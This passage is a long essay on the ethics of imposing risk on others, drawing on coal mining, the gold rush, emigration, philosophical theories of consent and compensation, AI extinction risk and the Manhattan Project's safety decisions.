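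Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, found that when new laws raised accident benefits, employers in three dangerous industries recovered part of the cost by paying non-union workers less. This suggests that the old wages had included some payment for bearing the loss from accidents. But workers could not easily use that money to buy insurance, because insurers found it hard to judge an individual customer's risk. Many families saved instead, which is an expensive way to prepare for a disaster that will strike only a few of them.

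Economists expect unregulated labour markets to protect workers when employers compete for them and workers can easily get information and leave their jobs (Fishback 1998). Some workers did leave jobs they thought too dangerous. Information was probably the bigger problem, since only fragmentary accident figures exist from before the 1880s. A miner could see that the roof above him was bad, but he would have struggled to compare the death rates of two mines.

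### Who takes care when the loss moves

Between 1911 and 1921, more than forty states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for accidents at work whether or not they were at fault. A death that had cost an employer about half a year's pay on average now cost between two and eight years' pay in most states. Fatal accident rates in manufacturing fell after the change, Fishback and Kantor report, as the evidence from Texas drillers and New England bankers would suggest, but the rates in coal mining rose.

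Fishback and Kantor suspect that the difference comes from what it cost employers to prevent accidents. A factory owner could put a guard on a machine once and protect everyone who used it. A mine owner could not easily supervise men scattered through separate rooms, where each miner decided for himself when to stop loading coal and prop the roof. Most miners were paid by the ton, so they earned nothing while setting props. Boal (2018) notes in *Work Intensity and Worker Safety in Early Twentieth-Century Coal Mining* that observers blamed the accidents on the resulting haste.

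Suppose setting a prop costs the miner 3 in lost pay and prevents an expected financial loss of 10. Hiring a foreman to enforce propping would cost the owner 30. The miner has a financial reason to set the prop if his family bears the loss. If the owner bears it instead, the miner no longer has that reason and the owner won't spend 30 to save 10, so moving the loss to the owner makes the mine more dangerous.

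But a payment to his widow would hardly have made a miner indifferent to his own death, and Fishback and Kantor offer their explanation only as speculation. Another possible explanation is that much of the loss never reached the owners. Aldrich notes that small companies paid essentially the same insurance premium whatever their accident record, and many coal firms were small. That might explain why deaths did not fall, but not why they rose. Under either explanation, shifting a loss makes people more careful only if the person who now bears it can prevent the accident cheaply and will pay less by doing so.

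Large coal companies tried to keep responsibility with the miners. According to Fishback, the companies pressed for safety regulations that the authorities enforced more against workers than against managers.

### Prospectors and emigrants

Prospectors in the California gold rush had more control over their risks than coal miners did, at least in the early years, when many worked for themselves or in small partnerships. They risked their savings on passage and equipment. Clay and Jones (2008), in *Migrating to Riches?*, used the 1850 and 1852 censuses and found that miners' gains were generally small or even zero.

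Many prospectors probably misjudged the odds because their news was out of date. *Wages in California During the Gold Rush* estimates that real wages rose sharply in the first years and then dropped abruptly after the mass of newcomers arrived. A man who set out because of reports of high pay knew what earlier arrivals had earned, but not how many other people had heard the same reports. His own arrival also pushed down the pay of everyone already there. This was an externality, but it fell largely on people who had taken the same risk.

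Emigrants to the United States faced danger for less time than miners did, and for a better return. Cohn (1984), in *Mortality on Immigrant Voyages to New York, 1836–1853*, sampled the passenger lists of 1,077 ships and found that about 10 per 1,000 passengers died each month at sea. That is a risk of about 1.4% on a six-week voyage, the same as roughly four years of work in an American soft-coal mine.

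In 1847, during the Irish famine, almost 11% of Irish emigrants to Canada died on the way, compared with 1.33% of passengers on ships from Ireland to New York, according to Cork Archives' *19th Century Cork Sutton Mariners, Sailing Ships and Crews*. The same source gives the death rate on nineteenth-century slave ships as about 10%, so the crossing to Canada that year was about as deadly as the voyages forced on enslaved people. A family choosing between New York and Canada could hardly have known how much the risks differed.

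For those who survived, the gains could be large. Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson (2012), in *Europe's Tired, Poor, Huddled Masses*, compared Norwegian men living in the United States in 1900 with their brothers in Norway, which removes many differences in family background. The emigrants earned about 70% more. This estimate uses the average pay for each man's occupation, because the censuses did not record individual earnings, and it leaves out emigrants who had died or gone home by 1900.

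If a migrant valued his own life at a hundred years' pay, a 1.4% risk of death would have been as bad for him as losing 1.4 years' pay. Gaining 0.7 of a year's pay for every year he worked in America, he would have made that up in two years. The risk and the pay gain come from different periods, but steamships had cut the voyage to under two weeks by the time most of the Norwegians sailed, so their risk was probably lower.

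Steam also made a bad decision easier to undo. Cohn's *Mass Migration under Sail* covers five million Europeans whose moves were mostly irreversible. Later migrants often went home, and Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson found that Norwegians who returned held better-paid jobs than those who had never left, despite coming from poorer families.

Poverty makes it harder to say that these people could have refused. The Norwegian emigrants' fathers were poorer than the fathers of men who stayed. A famine emigrant consented in the sense that he bought a ticket, but if the alternative was starvation, he had no tolerable way to decline. Selling him the ticket did not necessarily wrong him, since he would have been worse off without it. Some people were too poor to emigrate. In the 1850s, the passage cost more than a German labourer earned in a year.

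### People who had not chosen

Children sailed because their parents did. A miner's wife and children also bore part of his risk, because they would lose his wage if he died and might get nothing from his employer. Fishback and Kantor quote a government researcher who interviewed bereaved families in Pennsylvania. The researcher reported that many thought it useless to seek compensation because the witnesses usually worked for the same employer and feared for their jobs.

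Unlike the families, the farmers of California's Yuba valley had no connection with those who took the risk, the gold companies upstream. In hydraulic mining, these companies washed away hillsides with jets of water to get at the gold in the gravel, and let the debris run into the rivers. The federal circuit court for California described the scale of the mining in 1884, in *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co*. In 1855, miners had used hoses with nozzles no more than an inch wide. By the time of the case, nozzles were four to nine inches wide, and just one at the North Bloomfield mine discharged 185,000 cubic feet of water an hour. The companies had washed out more than 100 million cubic yards of gravel, and about 700 million remained.

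The debris raised the bed of the Yuba by 25 feet or more and buried over 15,000 acres of farmland. One farmer, Dr. Teegarden, had 1,200 of his 1,275 acres buried under three to five feet of sand and received no compensation. The citizens of Marysville had to keep raising their levees as the river rose. Each year they paid between 2% and 7% of the assessed value of their property in tax, much of it for the levees. The mining companies kept the gain and left most of the damage to others, though they had helped to build one levee for $86,000, of which the defendants paid 80%.

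The defendants argued that they had discharged debris for years without effective objection, and that dams could contain it in the future. Judge Sawyer rejected both arguments and permanently banned the discharges, but allowed applications to change the ban if someone built a safe and effective remedy. He refused to weigh the companies' losses against the farmers' rights. Judge Deady, who agreed with him, also doubted that anyone should have to live below such a dam for the sake of other people's private business. He compared living there to living in the path of an avalanche. His objection applied even if the dam never broke, so it covered the risk to people below as well as the damage already done.

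Some hydraulic mining continued after the ruling, though Legal Planet's *The First Federal Environmental Law Decision* (2011) credits it with ending the hugely lucrative practice. The North Bloomfield company later had to pay a $1,500 fine for ignoring the injunction. In 1893 Congress passed an act to regulate hydraulic mining and create a commission to oversee it, and the Ninth Circuit applied the act in *North Bloomfield Gravel Min. Co. v. United States*. Marysville's people had started building levees in about 1868, but the ruling came only in 1884, when most of the damage to the farms was already beyond repair.

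Native Californians suffered far more. Newcomers took their land and killed many of them, and New World Encyclopedia's *California Gold Rush* lists the California Genocide beside statehood as an outcome of the rush. A common figure for California's population in early 1848, about 10,000, excludes them. European immigrants elsewhere also benefited from dispossession, because much of the upward mobility open to unskilled men in America came through owning a farm, often on land that settlers or the government had taken from indigenous peoples. For these peoples, the gold rush and mass migration met none of the four conditions, and some of the newcomers' gains came at their expense.

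### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure how much consent matters to people. He compared death rates from various activities with estimates of their benefits, on the assumption that society had learned through experience to strike an acceptable balance. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones with similar benefits. If coal mining counts as voluntary, a society that accepted 3.5 deaths a year per thousand miners would accept only 3.5 per million people from an equally beneficial involuntary risk, which would still mean 350 deaths a year in a country of 100 million.

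The coal mines show the flaw in Starr's assumption. Miners endured a high death rate partly because they were poor and the law let employers avoid paying for accidents. That they kept working under those conditions isn't evidence that they would have found the risk acceptable under better ones.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about the risks and benefits of different activities. They also asked about several features that might explain people's reactions, such as whether the risk was voluntary, how soon the harm would appear and how many people it would affect. According to *Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of a later study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, they doubted Starr's hypothesis. They suggested that people may object to involuntary risks partly because such risks are also often catastrophic, unfair or out of their control.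 Nuclear power, for instance, frightens many people more than driving, although cars kill far more. That could be because drivers choose to drive, or because a reactor accident could harm a whole region at once, and comparing the two death rates can't show which. Starr's factor of a thousand is therefore not a reliable measure of how much consent affects the risks people will accept.

### What remains of the contrast

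The size of the worst outcome matters regardless of how people feel about consent. A mine explosion could kill the men underground, and a shipwreck could kill those aboard. In 1940, six mine explosions in the United States killed 276 men, which led to federal inspection but didn't threaten the country. Debris from hydraulic mining ruined a valley and endangered towns and rivers below it. Native Californians were the major exception to this limited harm, because the gold rush threatened the survival of entire peoples.

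Other people could also learn from limited disasters. About 40% of Norwegian emigrants in this period travelled on tickets paid for by friends or relatives, who could often tell them what to expect, although this information came only from survivors. American railways improved more systematically. Federal statistics published in 1889 and 1890 showed how many men died coupling freight cars and working their brakes, and in 1893 Congress required safer equipment. Between 1889 and 1901, according to Aldrich, coupling deaths fell from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand trainmen a year.

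Most of the miners and adult emigrants who died had also chosen to go, even if many had poor information and few alternatives. Other people could avoid the same risk by declining it. A Norwegian farmer who thought the crossing too dangerous, for example, could stay at home.

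## When it is wrong to put others at risk

People who live beside a chemical plant or under a flight path can't avoid the danger by staying at home, because home is where it reaches them. Putting them in that position is risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. An imposed risk fails at least one of the four conditions under which a dangerous venture is the venturer's own affair, so it needs some other defence. The argument that some technology projects have no such defence runs in four steps:

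1. Exposing people to a serious risk needs a justification that they could accept.
2. Consent, compensation or a fair share of the benefit can supply one.
3. Some technology projects offer none of these to most of the people they expose.
4. Those projects therefore wrong these people, even if no harm follows.

The argument has a gap. The second step is that any of these three things can justify a risk, but the conclusion follows only if nothing else can. Preventing a greater danger, for example, might also justify one.

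### Why a ban on imposed risk fails

The simplest way to support the first premise would be to give everyone a right not to face any risk they haven't agreed to. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that this would let you veto anyone's driving in your town, and let them veto your coal fire. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Moral theories were poorly suited to it because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), moral philosophers traditionally judged acts with known outcomes and left probabilities to decision theorists.

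In 1974, Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights would itself violate them. One answer is to ignore chances below some limit, such as one in a million. Nozick doubted that people who believe in rights could consistently do this, because they think that stealing even a penny violates rights. Hansson accepts that a small chance of a large harm is different from a small but certain harm, but he objects that a theory of rights gives no principled way to choose the limit. Another answer is to allow the risk but require compensation. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines both answers as ways of keeping a right against imposed risk without outlawing ordinary activities.

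The problem gets worse over longer periods. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) note that everyday acts have large, unforeseeable long-term effects. Combined with a standard rule against doing harm, this implies that people should do as little as possible, a conclusion Mogensen and MacAskill call absurd.

The first premise still holds because it requires only that imposing a risk be justified, which is possible without everyone's agreement. Hansson treats freedom from imposed risk as a right that other considerations can override, and asks which considerations are good enough. The premise also covers only serious risks, so nobody has to justify crossing a street. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, observes that even this has some tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo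 helped to start the First World War.

### One plant and its neighbours

Suppose a power plant has 1,000 neighbours. Over twenty years it will save each of them $6,000 on electricity ($300 a year), but it will also give each of them an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from a leak. On average one neighbour will die, and the chance of at least one death is 63%. Assume that each neighbour would need $5,000 to accept the risk, which implies a value of $5 million per life.

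The plant is justified under expected-value reasoning because its total benefit of $6 million exceeds its total expected harm of $5 million. Now suppose that the neighbours save only $2,000 each and the other $4 million goes to customers in a distant city. The plant is still justified because the totals are the same, but every neighbour is $3,000 worse off in expectation.

Hansson objects that under this method a large enough gain for one person can justify any loss to another. In his example, a factory has a gas leak, and the manager can either send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 people to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. Sending the repairman in minimizes expected deaths, at 0.9 instead of 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse, because it would be unfair to the repairman. Nine extra expected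 deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, but the example shows that the total isn't all that matters. Most people would find sending the repairman much more acceptable if he volunteered, even though the expected deaths would be the same.

The American legal scholar George Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, compared the risks that people impose on each other. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other anything for an ordinary accident. A pilot also endangers the people below, who pose no similar risk to him, so he should pay if he crashes into a house. Fletcher used the same reasoning to explain an English case in which a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay because his neighbours had imposed no similar risk on him. Fletcher thought the result would have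 been different in textile country, where many people had reservoirs.

By this test the plant owes compensation to the family of any neighbour it kills, however much cheap electricity it supplies. But Fletcher's theory is about who pays after an accident. He applied it to many reasonable activities that a court would not have stopped, so his test does not determine whether the plant should operate. Slavny (2024) argues in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* that two other considerations override reciprocity: who could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from it. For instance, if the operator could have prevented the leak with a cheap detector, that seems a better reason to make it pay than the fact that its neighbours don't run power plants.

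Hansson's proposal allows people to expose someone to a risk only within a wider system of risk-taking that is fair and leaves that person better off. He reached it by rejecting simpler rules. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed would ban most driving, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip. Allowing people to exchange only risks of the same kind would permit driving, but not an arrangement in which one town accepts a chemical factory and another accepts a steelworks. He therefore allows people to exchange different risks, as long as everyone gains overall.

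The first version of the plant passes if $6,000 is a fair share, because every neighbour gains. The second fails if it is the only such plant. The distant customers might, however, live in nine other towns, each with 1,000 people and a plant on the same terms. Each person would then save $2,000 from the local plant and $4,000 from the other nine, and the ten plants together would benefit everyone.

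The rule also requires fairness because Hansson worried about a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His proposal, which he calls preliminary, does not specify how large "the system" is. Almost any company could claim that its project belongs to the system of technological progress, which has made most people richer. If that were enough to satisfy the rule, the rule would exclude very little.

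### Judging before or after

Contractualism, the theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if every set of rules allowing it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. It compares individual complaints one at a time and never adds them up, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Contractualists disagree about whether to measure complaints by people's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by the outcomes they are expected to end up with (*ex post*).

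Johann Frick defends the first view with an example that *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. If Ann were the only child, and full health were worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine would have an expected value of 9.99, compared with 8 for the first. Anyone acting for Ann would choose the second, and the same reasoning applies to every other child, although about a thousand of them will die. Scanlon at first judged by outcomes but later changed his position, crediting Frick's article.

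Judged beforehand, the first version of the plant is acceptable because each neighbour has a prospective net gain of $1,000. In the second, a neighbour has a prospective loss of $3,000, and whether the plant may run depends on how the city's gains are spread. If 100,000 customers save $40 each, the neighbour has the strongest complaint, and the plant should not run. If 400 customers save $10,000 each, a customer denied those savings would have the strongest complaint, so the plant may run.

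Rüger's main objection is that this approach gives too much importance to not knowing who the victim will be. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one box weaker than the rest. You must choose between a shot that kills the hostage in the weak box and shots that permanently disfigure the other 25, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her under contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, the fatal shot gives each hostage slightly higher expected well-being (about 9.62 against 9.52), so under Frick's theory you should let the villain kill whoever is inside. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should matter. The same difficulty arises for the plant if a blood test could reveal which neighbour a leak would kill.

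Judged afterwards, the plant probably kills somebody, and a death is far worse than paying more for electricity. Both versions therefore seem to fail. The usual objection is that this reasoning would also forbid air travel, since falling debris will eventually hit someone who never flies. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, replies that it forbids much less if victims receive compensation. In his example, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths and each face a one in a million chance of injury. Debris hits Jeb, a farmer, who loses an arm. If $500,000 would fully compensate him, air travel is acceptable as long as he receives it.

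Endörfer then uses the example to argue against those who judge risks before the outcome is known. A one in a million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents. Judged beforehand, paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents and giving the injured nothing is just as good as paying the injured $500,000 each, and paying everyone a dollar is better. He thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that the dollar he already received was his compensation.

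Compensation can't justify the power plant in the same way. Nozick defined full compensation as leaving a person no worse off than if the act had never happened, and no payment does this for someone who has died. Endörfer accepts that his theory is demanding here but allows an exception. If speeding ambulances kill one person and save two who would otherwise have died, they may speed. By the same reasoning, the plant could run if it replaced a coal plant whose smoke would kill two of the neighbours. This supplies the reason missing from the argument's second step, which is that a project can be justified because it prevents more deaths than it causes.

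Endörfer's theory is also unclear about when a death is foreseeable. He says that a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people has a chance of roughly 1 in *n* of suffering it, but also that the chance of at least one victim must be close to 100%. The plant meets the first condition exactly, but its chance of killing at least one neighbour is only 63%. Ten identical plants, each with its own 1,000 neighbours, would almost certainly kill somebody. Read strictly, the theory might therefore permit one plant but forbid ten, even though each neighbour faces the same risk in both cases.

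| Test | Neighbours receive the whole $6 million | Neighbours receive $2 million and distant customers $4 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reciprocity | Operator must compensate victims | Operator must compensate victims |
| Mutually beneficial exchange | Allowed if the share is fair | Refused unless the neighbours gain elsewhere |
| Contractualism, judged beforehand | Allowed | Depends on how much each customer gains |
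| Contractualism, judged afterwards | Refused if a death is foreseeable | Refused if a death is foreseeable |

Some philosophers have tried to combine the two kinds of contractualism. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. This would at least explain why the neighbours might object to the plant even in the 37% of cases where nobody dies.

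### When the risk falls on everyone

The third premise is that some projects put people at risk, most of whom have not consented and receive neither compensation nor a fair share of the benefits. The clearest candidates are projects that could kill everyone. Häggström's example is OpenAI's release of a powerful AI model. Just before the company released GPT-5, he wrote that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people for permission to risk their lives.

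Asking each person exposed to the risk for consent would be hopeless, because no large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto. Hansson thinks anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which the risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks nothing like this has happened. Even if it did happen in the United States, the voters would represent only about 4% of the people exposed.

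Compensation doesn't justify imposing a risk of extinction either. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what people could realistically repair, and extinction is the extreme case. Payment in advance is possible in theory, but at the rate the plant's neighbours would accept, a 1% risk would cost $50,000 per person. For eight billion people, that is $400 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. A developer could pay that much only out of the gains from success, so the payment would really be a share of the benefit.

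The third premise therefore depends on whether everyone gets a fair share of the benefit. A defender of the project has most to say here, because a technology that cured most diseases could help almost everybody. But people would not benefit equally from the gamble. Suppose success would add twenty years to everyone's life, failure would kill everyone immediately, and each person cares only about their own expected years of life. A woman of 75 with ten years left should accept any risk of failure below 20/30, or about 67%. A man of 20 with 65 years left should accept only a risk below 20/85, or about 24%. For a patient with one year left, the limit is 20/21, or about 95%.

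At a risk of 30%, the woman gains 11 years on average and the man loses 5.5. If complaints are judged before the outcome is known, contractualism would seem to favour the gamble, because her complaint against a ban is larger than his against going ahead. Hansson's rule would let the man refuse, because the gamble doesn't benefit him. The conflict is partly about timing, because if another ten years of work would make the technology safe, the man could wait for it but the woman probably couldn't. Many old people would refuse the gamble anyway for the sake of their grandchildren, so age is a poor guide to how people would vote.

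The ambulance argument offers another defence. A 1% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the project would have to save more lives than that compared with a slower, safer alternative. This isn't impossible, since tens of millions of people die every year and a cure for most diseases would not have to arrive much sooner. But the calculation depends on the risk estimate. At 10%, the project would need to save 800 million, and Häggström judges the present risk from AI to be well into double digits. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that they have failed to do so.

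The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept an extinction risk from AI of up to 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. He calls such a limit a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying it to each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that people should refuse every such gamble unless it lowers the overall risk of extinction or prevents something even worse. One reply to the post points out that a successful project might make the world permanently safe, so the gambles need not continue forever. This would be a strong defence only if the developer could show that such an outcome was likely.

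Future people can't vote or receive payment, so somebody living has to speak for them. Expected-value reasoning can include them. If there are 10<sup>16</sup> potential future people, as Nick Bostrom estimates, even a one in a million chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. Including them is harder under contractualism, which relies on individuals' complaints, because it is unclear whose complaint counts if extinction means that these people never exist. Häggström regards the question as an impractical detour when the people alive now have so much to lose. He seems to be right as far as the third premise is concerned, since it needs only one large group of people who were offered nothing.

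The premise therefore holds on consent and compensation for any project with a real chance of killing everyone. Whether it holds on benefits depends on what the project commits to. A developer that has bound itself to share the gains has a much better answer than one that only expects them to spread.

### Whether a risk wrongs people when nothing happens

If the argument is right, a project can wrong people it never hurts. One defense of this view is that a risk is itself a kind of loss. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people reduces their freedom by taking away safe options. If someone hides traps in a field, a walker has fewer safe routes across it even if he misses every trap. Critics doubt that he has lost anything that matters to him if he never learns of the traps and had no wish to take another route.

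But the conclusion doesn't depend on this theory, because people can wrong someone without harming them. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets anyone point a six-chambered gun with five bullets at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, provided they pay for any injury. The rule is clearly unacceptable, and a stranger who got the empty chamber would still have good reason to be angry.

Hansson describes an engineer who sends a heavy load over an unreinforced bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds, a moral theory based only on actual outcomes implies that she did the right thing. Such a theory also can't help her decide, because she doesn't yet know what will happen.

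Someone who is put at risk but not injured usually has nothing to claim damages for, so this wrong mainly entitles people to have the risk stopped. Judge Deady took a similar view in the California mining case when he doubted that anyone should have to live below a dam that might break. The only possible remedy for a risk of extinction is to stop it beforehand.

The conclusion holds only where all three premises do. If a project prevents more deaths than it risks and its benefits are shared fairly, imposing the risk may not wrong anyone, even if the project goes badly. Those who judge a risk by what was known beforehand think air travel was justified and Jeb was unlucky, although he may still be owed help.

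### Sharing the danger

Those in charge of a dangerous project don't gain other people's consent by facing the same danger themselves, though people sometimes defend such projects on that ground. Airline passengers reasonably find it reassuring that the pilot would die with them in a crash, but they also agreed to the flight by buying tickets. The people in the houses below didn't agree to it, and having a pilot on board gives them no more say over the flight than they would have over a drone.

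Under Fletcher's test, sharing a danger is different from exchanging risks. Two pilots in the same airspace impose risks on each other. A pilot and a householder may die in the same crash, but only the pilot created the risk. Competing AI companies may endanger each other, so they have little ground to complain about one another. But they may also endanger the rest of the world, which does not endanger them in return.

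Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends starting with three roles that a person can combine: being exposed to a risk, benefiting from it and deciding about it. The pilot has all three, because he is exposed, earns a salary and can refuse to take off in a storm, while the householder is only exposed. Increasing the pilot's exposure would not give the householder a benefit or a say in the decision.

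Häggström begins his essay with a taxi at an opening drawbridge. The driver asks his three passengers for permission to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He has to ask even though he would die with them. If they refuse, his own willingness to take the chance is no reason to overrule them. It shows only how much risk he will accept with his own life, and people differ greatly about that.

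Sharing a danger does not by itself justify imposing it on others. If it did, anyone reckless enough to risk their own life could risk everyone else's too. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb would also have died if it had ignited the atmosphere, but that did not mean anyone else had agreed to the risk.

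## The Manhattan Project, with public gains and public risks

The American government paid for the Manhattan Project and owned what it produced. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war, and taxpayers would have lost that money if the bomb had not worked. No company stood to earn a fortune from the project. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025) estimates that the project employed 500,000 to 600,000 people. Most of them didn't know what they were helping to make.

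The Manhattan Project was careful about some dangers and careless about others, and profit explains little of the difference. If profit were the main reason people endanger others, a project whose gains and risks were both public should have been unusually careful.

### A contract for one dollar

In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plants that would make plutonium for bombs. DuPont was reluctant. The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* reports that the firm was short of technical staff and thought regular production in 1945 was unlikely. DuPont agreed after Groves told its managers that the outcome of the war might depend on them.

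Under the contract, the government repaid DuPont's costs, took all the patent rights and covered any losses or liabilities. DuPont's fee was one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its managers wanted to avoid that accusation again. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, they also wanted protection from hazards that nobody could predict.

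The contract removed almost all of DuPont's potential financial gains and losses. If both shares are treated as zero, the formula for the private risk threshold becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. DuPont had no financial reason to accept or refuse, so it decided on other grounds, such as patriotism and reputation.

A promise to cover every loss would normally create moral hazard, but two things reduced it here. DuPont, unlike the insured factory owner who stopped checking the valves, saved nothing by skipping a precaution, because the government would have paid for the precaution. The government could also watch its contractors, which few insurers can do. The Manhattan District, the army organisation that ran the project, made its main contractors run accident-prevention programmes and, once they employed a thousand people, hire a full-time safety engineer.

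Haste was still a danger. The only working reactor at the start of 1943 ran at 0.2 kilowatts, and making one gram of plutonium a day required at least 2,500 times as much power. Smyth remarks that in peacetime "no engineer or scientist in his right mind" would have attempted such a large increase in one stage. But Groves moved the main plant from Tennessee to a remote site at Hanford, in Washington State, because an accident might have spread radioactive material over nearby towns.

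DuPont left Hanford in 1946, as it had said it would. Four years later it agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb, again for its costs plus one dollar, as Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported. The lack of profit did not keep the company from helping to make a far more destructive weapon.

### Accidents at work

Between January 1943 and June 1945, 62 of the project's workers died in accidents and 3,879 suffered disabling injuries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014). Injury rates were about 62% below those of private industry. The Manhattan District's official safety history (1947) gives the time worked as about 848 million hours, which implies roughly 0.15 deaths a year per thousand full-time workers, compared with 3.53 in American soft-coal mines at the start of the century. Construction is a closer comparison, since 54 of the dead were construction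 employees, and the project's injury rates in construction were also far below those of private firms.

These favourable figures come from the organisation they describe, and they exclude Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. *How to die at Los Alamos* (Wellerstein, 2015) lists 24 deaths there up to September 1946. Twelve came before July 1945, and eight of those seem to have happened at work. Los Alamos therefore had about 11% of the project's deaths at work, but only about 5% of its employees at the end of 1944. The comparison is rough because there were so few deaths, but the official average probably makes the project look somewhat safer than it was.

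Even so, the safety record was good, partly because accidents used up working time and delayed the bomb. The Manhattan District estimated that its safety programme had saved 94 lives and 814,000 working days at a cost of $2.8 million. Owners of nuclear reactors have a similar reason to prevent faults that would shut their reactors down.

A cancer that appeared in 1965 did not delay the Manhattan Project. Stafford Warren, the project's medical chief, thought normal industrial practice was good enough unless radiation caused "prompt, clear-cut biological changes". Many fatal radiation injuries develop only after years without symptoms, so this standard ignored some of the worst harm. *AEC health and safety during first 32 years* attributes only six of 321 deaths in the atomic programme to nuclear causes. Such a count is likely to miss cancers in people who had left the programme long before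 they fell ill.

Secrecy made it harder for workers to protect themselves, since they had agreed to take a job without knowing how likely it was to harm them. Emily Strasser, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, quotes a project memo of July 1945 about giving other jobs to workers who had been exposed to health hazards. Its author worried that the moves would arouse suspicion, and that workers who learned of permanent damage to their health would lose their "spirit and willingness".

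### Whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic weapons. Edward Teller asked whether an explosion could heat the air so much that its nitrogen nuclei would fuse. The energy released might make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, was worried enough to take a train from California to consult Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago. Compton later recalled that the two men thought further experiments were needed (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

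Hans Bethe, soon to lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that the calculation quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer, and that Emil Konopinski later did much better calculations at Los Alamos. Bethe was certain the reaction would not happen before Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, took place on July 16, 1945. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets that morning on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

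The best-known written calculation is a 1946 report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and made pessimistic assumptions wherever they lacked data. They assumed, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy, and that each fusion would release the largest plausible amount. The losses still always exceeded the gains. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the ratio of losses to gains never fell below 1.6, and got that low only at billions of degrees. The Trinity bomb had roughly a hundred-millionth of the energy needed to heat enough air to such a temperature.

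The report's last sentence calls further work "highly desirable". Häggström treats this as a doubt that the project's leaders disregarded when they went ahead with Trinity, but the report came out a year after the test. His claim that they lacked proof is better supported. Wiescher and Langanke confirm that before Trinity nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured this in the 1950s and found that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the measurements.

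The physicists at Trinity therefore had a strong theoretical argument with a wide safety margin, and the remaining danger was that they had overlooked something. The explosion released much more energy than they expected, which showed they could make mistakes, but an error of that size was far smaller than the margin.

The limit of "three in a million" has a much weaker source, a 1959 magazine interview with Compton by the novelist Pearl Buck. By her account, he said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly less. Bethe replied in 1976 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* argues that her account is probably right because Compton never disputed it. But he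 died three years after it appeared, and his silence is weak evidence for a number that no known wartime calculation contains. Horgan's article gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

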